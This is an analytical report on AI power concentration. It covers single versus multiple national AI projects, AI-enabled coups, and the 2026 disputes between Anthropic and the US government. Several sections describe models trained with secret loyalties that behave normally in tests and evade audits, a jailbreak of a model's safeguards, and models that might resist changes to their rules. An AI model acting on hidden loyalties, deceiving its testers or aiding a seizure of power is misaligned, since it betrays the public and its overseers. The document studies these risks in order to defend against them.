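It is unclear whether a single Western project would race China more or less than several would, though the paper's best guess is that racing would intensify. Pooling chips in one project could speed up the US, lengthening its lead and leaving more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the US down. A single project would also probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically hard even with a comfortable lead.

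John Wentworth, commenting on LessWrong, thought the most important consideration had been overlooked, which was that centralising would massively slow down progress. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began. Supporters of the claim point to fusion power, where many groups in the 1960s were testing different reactors and learning quickly. Then advocates of one design, a very large tokamak, won most of the government's money for about half a century, and most research on the alternatives stopped. Sceptics reply that fusion needed magnets, materials and electronics that nobody had in the 1960s, so governments may have centralised the research because it was hard. If Wentworth's side is right about fusion, the example shows that a single project can stop looking for new approaches, but it is weaker evidence of how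 fast a project can scale up an approach that already works, which is what pooling chips would be for.

Slower progress could be an advantage because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment. Davidson and Hadshar conceded that they had treated bureaucracy only as a reason the US might not pull further ahead. They still disliked it as a way of slowing down, because it makes people less competent at everything, including safety. An American slowdown would also be of limited use if China kept going. A better argument for one project, which Davidson and Hadshar agreed with, is that it is easier to stop than several. If its researchers saw early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could halt and investigate without first persuading competitors to do the same.

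### Theft of the weights

Merging the companies would make the weights harder to steal but give thieves more reason to try, and the authors do not know which effect is larger. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could draw on the government's best defences. But it might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones, before those defences are ready. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, and so have more potential spies. In one of the authors' examples, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000.

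Several commenters thought this understated the case for merging, because a thief needs to break into only the weakest company. In one commenter's invented example, a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project and only a 33% chance against each of three companies, so the chance of at least one success against the three is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The authors replied that security only has to be good enough for the risk involved, and that they expected the US government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth and perhaps the fifth of RAND's security levels. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable intelligence services. If they are right, the chance for each company falls far below 33%, and the calculation gives much less reason to merge.

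Another commenter objected that a model of a given ability is equally useful to a thief whoever owns it. The authors answered that the merger itself would convince China that AGI mattered and that the US wanted to dominate. That reply was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that China's state security minister publicly describes American AI as a serious risk, because China would learn less from a merger.

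They are more confident that centralising would keep weights from terrorists and minor states than from China. Those groups would find the theft harder and would have no special new reason to attempt it.

### Concentration of power

A single project would concentrate power, which the paper describes as the most serious drawback, though one of uncertain size. No competitor would be left with both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because a monopolist does not have to sell its best models to keep customers. The project would also work more closely with the government. Several companies might each deal with different officials, but a single project would probably have the president's attention.

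One commenter doubted the point about access because a monopolist could charge very high prices and would therefore want to sell. The authors replied that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the strongest for itself. Designing the project well might help, for example by limiting what it could spend on lobbying or media companies. But competing companies share their technology because they would otherwise lose business, while a monopolist would share it only because a rule required it, and a project with enormous power might ignore the rule.

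Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think good design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. One reader who thought AI takeover more likely would prefer control by almost any human group. Davidson and Hadshar answered that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, and that merging the projects might make AI takeover more likely by provoking China.

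They also deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. A government can get what it needs through contracts, without owning a project. Regulators could keep any one developer from gaining a decisive lead. For example, they could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Rivals would then be at most a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, and at most four months behind if it grew a thousandfold. The rule would keep the gap in capability roughly fixed during an intelligence explosion, provided the leader still obeyed it.

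### One bad draw or one good one

The most developed objection in the comments is that more projects make a misaligned AGI more likely. The commenter compares each attempt at AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs, and thinks a single bad draw could be fatal because destroying humanity is easier than defending it. With the commenter's example of a 5% risk per draw, and if the risks are independent, three projects have a 14% chance of producing at least one misaligned AGI and six have a 26% chance.

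Davidson replied that "one good apple saves the bunch" is as plausible as one bad apple spoiling it. A single responsible company could find a way to align AI and share the method, or produce experimental evidence of AI scheming that frightened every other developer into acting. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

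Suppose each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the chance that at least one fails is 99%. Someone who thinks a good AGI can contain a bad one should therefore want several projects, and someone who thinks it cannot should want as few as possible. Davidson expects good projects to matter more than bad ones for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. The objector doubts that companies would give competitors a valuable alignment method. In practice, the projects' outcomes would not be independent, because companies copy one another's techniques and hire one another's staff, so all five could easily make the same mistake.

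### Would a good winner be acceptable?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argues that a project with enough power to take over the world wrongs everybody else, whatever it intends to do. Countries, organisations and individuals would suddenly live at its mercy. Some of them might be happy with the outcome, but they would still not be free, just as a slave with a kind master is not free. He compares such power to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner rule everyone and corrupts those who use it. He considers it legitimate to gain influence by persuading people or selling them things they want, because they can refuse.

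He also explains why a well-meaning winner might not stay that way. People behave decently partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do and can criticise them or stop cooperating. Someone with a decisive lead no longer faces that pressure. A project with that lead would also attract ambitious people, so its founders' good character would not protect it for long.

Cotton-Barratt makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project. He accepts that it might be the best available option, and wants whoever chooses it to acknowledge its flaws. He thinks several projects would ease much of the problem, although a handful could collude. He also thinks an international coalition would be better than one country, but would still lack legitimacy without its citizens' agreement, which would be hard to get during a fast intelligence explosion.

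### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a concentration of power could lead to a seizure of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, lawmakers voted the decree down in under three hours, and the president backed down before dawn.

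If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a leader could replace the people who might refuse to support a coup. A coup would then need only a very small group, or even one person, and could happen in an established democracy. Davidson's personal estimate of the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years is about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The risk is low while armies consist of people and rises as they automate.

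These people are also the ones best able to notice if the AI has aims of its own. A leader who got rid of them and staged a coup might therefore be handing power to the AI.

### Three routes to a coup

The authors identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. This would mostly help a head of government, who already has legal authority over the army and civil service and could present the AI's loyalty as an ordinary application of the chain of command. An emergency would make that loyalty easier to justify. Openly loyal AI would be less useful to a company head, because no defence ministry would knowingly buy drones that obeyed a supplier's chief executive. A company head could still fill the company with loyal AI, and would then have little to fear from a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI.

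A company head is better placed than a head of government to give AI models hidden loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. A chief executive who controls training could build such a loyalty into models that the government later uses in its weapons or offices. A head of government would usually need accomplices among the engineers, unless the government already ran the project. The compromised models would behave normally in tests and act on their loyalty only during a coup. They might also do much of the research on later models, and could pass the loyalty on to them. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so a minority of compromised systems might be enough.

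Exclusive access means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to build up their own power. They could have it plan strategy, find weaknesses in government computers or write persuasive propaganda. A head of government could get the same advantage by ordering a developer to supply the model to the executive branch but not to Congress, the courts or the opposition. This is the closest of the three conditions to existing today, because companies already use their newest models before releasing them.

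A national project would bring together the head of government, who has legal authority and an army, and the head of the project, who would control the training and have the first use of each model. While AI companies are independent, each kind of leader lacks something the other has. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and designing any such project to resist coups.

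### Splitting pre-training from products

These papers propose several safeguards, and a determined leader would try to remove all of them. One is a compromise between a single project and several. Forethought suggests that one project could do the pre-training and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In a more detailed version, given in a comment under the post, the project would also test for catastrophic risks and do any further training those tests required, but nothing else. More than five companies would turn the results into products. No Western company could race to pre-train a bigger model, and the project could not charge monopoly prices or spend the profits on politics.

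This would work well against a project head who wanted ordinary wealth or influence, but much less well against one who wanted to take over, because they would still hold the weights of the most capable model. The proposal also lets the project train AI agents for AI research, and those agents could secretly adapt the model for some other purpose. The companies would notice if the project stopped sending them models, but might not know that a better one existed. Cotton-Barratt thinks a similar arrangement might help, but warns that it still leaves a single point of control. A head of government who controlled the project could also lift the ban by order, unless Congress had written it into law and had some way to enforce it.

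### Sharing access with several bodies

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers give capable AI to several bodies, such as legislatures, courts and independent overseers, so that no small group has sole access to it. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

A leader could remove this safeguard most easily if the other bodies reached the models through the developer's own servers, because the developer could cut them off, though they would at least know that something was wrong. If Congress and the courts ran their own copies, a leader would have to seize the computers. This arrangement best resists a coup, but it is also the hardest to secure against foreign spies, because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Giving these bodies slightly older models would be a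 reasonable compromise, as long as the models were good enough to help people recognise what the newest one was doing.

Dividing power among several bodies can also fail if they all depend on the same thing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a formal threat model, compares dividing power to the old practice of splitting an army into rival forces to make coups harder. It finds that the division helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. Such a coalition would need at least one member from each path, and finding one is known in mathematics as a hitting-set problem.

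Suppose a president tries to stay in office illegally, and there are three ways to stop him. Congress could uncover the plan with its own AI, a court could order the main developer to cut off his access, or the army could switch to a second supplier's models. If all three sets of models run on one cloud provider's computers, he needs only that provider's help. If the second supplier's models run elsewhere, he needs at least two accomplices. A fourth overseer who used the first provider would make no difference, so counting the accomplices a leader would need is more useful than counting the bodies that have access.

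### Audits for hidden loyalties

Auditors could check a model for secret loyalties before anyone uses it in a weapon or a ministry, but this is hard to do from outside. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and evade black-box audits, in which the auditor only asks questions and reads the answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. That behaviour was easy to see, and xAI said it was unintended, so it is a better example of a model favouring its owner than of a model hiding a loyalty.

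The difficulty of detecting a secret loyalty depends on its kind. A narrow loyalty might make the model respond to a secret phrase with one fixed action, which is hard to trigger by accident. A broad loyalty would let the model judge for itself when and how to help its principal, the person it secretly serves, and this is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad judgement. However, a secret loyalty must favour somebody in particular, so auditors can list likely beneficiaries and test how the model treats each of them. Kwon and colleagues see this as an advantage over searching for misalignment in general.

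Even a good audit would not stop a company head who showed the auditors one model and deployed another, or who inserted the loyalty afterwards. Auditors would have to inspect the weights and training records, and the customer would need a way to check that it had received the same model. A head of government could dismiss the auditors or classify their findings, and findings that reached the public only after the leader controlled the army would come too late to prevent a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worried that society might become unable to understand what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately caused confusion.

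### Rules written into models

Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Automation removes the check that people provide when they can refuse to carry out orders. Training models to refuse comes closest to restoring that check, because the models would be carrying out the orders instead.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models from American and Chinese developers respond to requests for help gaining power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. When the loser would be a whole society, they refused 41.3% and gave at least some help with the rest. The test found no evidence that they were more likely to refuse a power grab by someone already dominant than one by a newcomer. The odds of refusal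 roughly doubled when the request came from an AI agent, which might slightly hinder a leader who passed orders through agents.

The requests named no illegal methods, some scenarios were fictional, and the researchers had turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, so these figures do not mean that most models would help with a coup. But refusal rates varied widely, and some models refused almost no requests, so a plotter with a choice of models could pick one of those.

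A leader of an AI project could have the rule trained out of the model. The few engineers needed for this might refuse or tell others, but if AI did the training, the rule would survive only if that AI also refused to remove it. A model that resisted every change to its rules would be safer from a plotter, but safety researchers have good reason to be wary of one, because they want people to be able to correct a model whose values turn out to be wrong. Requiring several independent people to approve any change would be a better compromise, but only if the leader couldn't replace them.

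A head of government who did not own the model would have to make the company change the rule, and the company could refuse, go to court and tell the public. With several companies, the government could switch to a more compliant one, but the others would see it happen. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who decides what a model may do for the government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot.

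## The US government's orders to Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic and the US government clashed twice in 2026. First, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to try to make the company drop its limits on military use of Claude. Later, the government used export law to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market in less than a day. The government owned no part of the company, so the two clashes are the best evidence so far of how well a state can control an AI lead it does not own.

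### The dispute with the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those barring lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

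These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon objected to accepting any terms from a supplier. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military without restrictions.

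Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to both the military and Anthropic, to choose between them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. The next morning, one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

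Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, or hide biases and backdoors in it. Governments have good reason to worry about this, because whoever trains a model could give it a secret loyalty. But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of its kind, and Lin found that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivering it. The remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. If secret loyalties are the danger, auditing every supplier would make more sense than excluding the one that argued with the department.

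Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a better argument for the Pentagon in his response to Lin's ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which everyone agreed it could do, but it does not justify ordering other companies to shun Anthropic.

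### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and punished it without first letting it respond. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute at issue in her case. Congress wrote that statute to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from those systems, but not from the rest of the government or from all dealings with defense contractors.

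The Pentagon won the other case, in the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals. The court declined in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

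The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the government cannot lawfully impose the wider ban. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal the August decision. Anthropic said it was considering further review of the September decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

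Anthropic got its first court protection after four weeks and Lin's final judgment after six months. That is quick for a constitutional case, but an intelligence explosion could be over within that time.

### The June export order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

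On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the same source, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

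Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. The department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

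David Sacks gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could reach dangerous hacking abilities that Fable was supposed to block. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks said this had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government, but Hegseth made that harder to believe when he wrote of the decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The White House reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials did not mention this in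 their talks about Fable.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also said that the letter contained no specifics, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases. It later tested a range of other models, including weaker ones of its own, and reported that they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report.

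Anthropic has a stake in how its product is judged, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to tell whether officials knew something the critics did not.

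The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls lists three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail:

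- The government gets early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test their safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It works with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary industry standard.

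Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the order modestly improved one safeguard and greatly increased the government's access to future models.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

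OpenAI initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers, at the government's request. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing before release and expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. But the testing is not really voluntary if a company that declines it can lose its best model the same evening. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

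### What each legal power can compel

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

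Model weights fit these rules fairly well, but somebody using Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that regulators have classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not. The department could argue that foreigners might distil the model from its answers, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they would help someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the second theory arguable. The Harvard essay doubts both, partly because the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the order.

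Even if the order was lawful, export controls can only stop a company from sharing its technology. They cannot make it hand a model to the government or change how the model behaves. They also do not stop employees who are American citizens or permanent residents from using the model internally. Such an order would badly hurt a company that wanted to sell access to its best model, but a company secretly using that model to build a better one could carry on without its foreign researchers.

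The government's power as a customer depends on how much a company needs its money. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company raised about 400 times as much when it went public in November. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government can only punish a supplier by leaving if it has an alternative. In April, while the government was defending its ban in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. If Anthropic had a decisive lead, the government would have no comparable alternative.

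The Defense Production Act, by contrast, can make a company sell. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did. As Lin observed, the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared it a danger. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard finds it still unclear how the act would have applied to Anthropic's terms of service. Making a company deliver an existing product ahead of other orders is different from making it accept the buyer's terms or train a new model without the limits it considers essential.

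None of these laws clearly lets a president take over a company. After President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. A president who wanted to own Anthropic would probably need it too, but a letter was enough to get the company's models switched off.

### A check that needs no explanation

Some people would let a company hold the lead because a state could restrain it, and they can cite the events of 12 June. The government shut down the best models of Anthropic, the leading company, within about five hours of sending its letter, faster than any shareholder, trustee or competitor has stopped an AI company. Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was mistaken and no court had ruled it legal.

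The same facts also support people who fear the state more than they fear a company. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes' warning and no detailed reasons, and Kessler confirmed that the other departments that normally review export licences did not have to sign off. Anthropic had just spent months in court against the same administration. A president who wanted to punish a company for refusing to help with something illegal could use the same kind of letter, and the public might not learn the real reason.

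During the partial release of Mythos, from 26 to 30 June, the executive branch decided which organisations could use what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity model in the world. Officials had a plausible security reason, and the arrangement was brief. But a head of government who could extend it indefinitely would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, even without owning the developer.

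The speed of the June order is also only limited evidence that a government could restrain a company with a decisive lead. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of Amazon's report, and Amazon's researchers could test Fable because Anthropic had released it. Officials would get no such report about a model that its developer kept to itself, and a company that already had a decisive lead might not obey an order.

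The two sides' stated positions on the remedy are closer than the fight suggests. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that independent testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a system into law. Such a law would make the government's check more predictable and harder to abuse, but slower. Asked about the lack of general rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

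### Should the government own the companies?

The clash with the Pentagon also revived an older argument about nationalisation. In March, Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He did not claim to know whether the government would try to nationalise AI.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the government should take ownership of the AI companies and give their owners nothing. Spencer Ackerman wrote it after readers took his October column for a plan to rescue the companies with public money. He regards ownership as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. That would be difficult, since the act is mainly a way to direct production, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it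 takes. The events of 2026 also weaken his argument in one respect, because they showed that the government could already overrule these owners. Public ownership would therefore add less control than he implies, and it would give that control to the officials who wrote the June letter.

Other proposals stop short of a full takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public wealth fund to take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. His plan would share profits more reliably than control, because Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the general vote. A government that held half of the company's ordinary voting shares would therefore have only about a quarter of that vote. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks warned against nationalisation, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes.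 According to Fortune (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the administration already has stakes in 20 private companies, though others dispute the figure.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should nationalise the two companies if investors reject them. Investors have since backed Anthropic.

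Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and the milder proposal that the government take shares or a cut of the profits. In his article for the R Street Institute, he argues that markets reveal which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to pick winners, and companies would compete for political favour. He prefers to address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The June order supports his fear of political control, but it also shows that keeping companies private does not prevent it. The general rules Thierer favours would have protected Anthropic better than its private ownership did.

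Cowen argued in March that nationalising AI would give the lead to America's competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software projects (summarised in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race*, 2026). Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, also thought the June order was the kind of move that could cripple AI progress. If he is right about government competence, the state's power has a practical limit as well as a legal one, because it can seize weights and data centres but cannot make researchers stay or do good work.

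That limit would disappear if AI took over the research. A government that seized the weights would then have the AI that does the research, and could keep improving the model even after every employee had resigned. It would still need people to run the data centres and enough expertise to notice when the models were going wrong. But a takeover that would ruin a frontier company today could then succeed.

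## A lead for the democracies: Amodei's argument and its critics

Dario Amodei has argued since 2024 that a group of democracies should hold the lead together while private companies keep building the models. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he called this group an entente, or loose alliance. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) before attacking it. The members would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of its benefits to countries that supported them (the carrot). As more countries joined, even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper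 hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The coalition would hold the lead only in a loose sense. Its members would share chips, safety rules and defence, but they would not jointly own a developer. American companies would keep the model weights, and the US government would still be best placed to give those companies orders.

### From the entente to a coalition with rules

The plan concerns "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

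Amodei's main fear is that a dictatorship will be the first to gain a decisive AI lead. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and AI could free them from that limit, just as it could make a coup easier in a democracy. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies, and last about AI companies. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "curious" that the head of an AI company ranks AI companies last. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), China's security agencies have already used facial recognition and biometric data throughout Xinjiang, and its military has bought commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

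Amodei has changed his mind most about speed. In 2024 he wanted the democracies to scale quickly. In January 2026 he still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he wanted to slow down, provided that American companies slowed by no more than their lead over Chinese projects.

He has also become stricter about what democracies may do with AI. In January he wrote that they should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance of their own people and mass propaganda completely. He found it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, turned these limits into proposals for law:

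- Fully autonomous weapons must respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch.
- The government may not use such weapons at home.
- It may no longer buy Americans' data from private companies in order to analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government can use AI at least as capable as the government's.

Countries would need similar safeguards to join the coalition. Like-minded democracies would join first, then any country prepared to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

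### How chip controls might keep the lead

The coalition's main tool is its control of advanced chips. Developers need huge numbers of them to train frontier models and serve customers, and companies in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply chain. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its models to help build the next ones. Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings.

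The US has far more chips than China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one. Export controls are only part of the reason. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a difference in spending. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year.

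But Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The export rules allow this because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The US government has also cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, David Lawder of Reuters reported in May.

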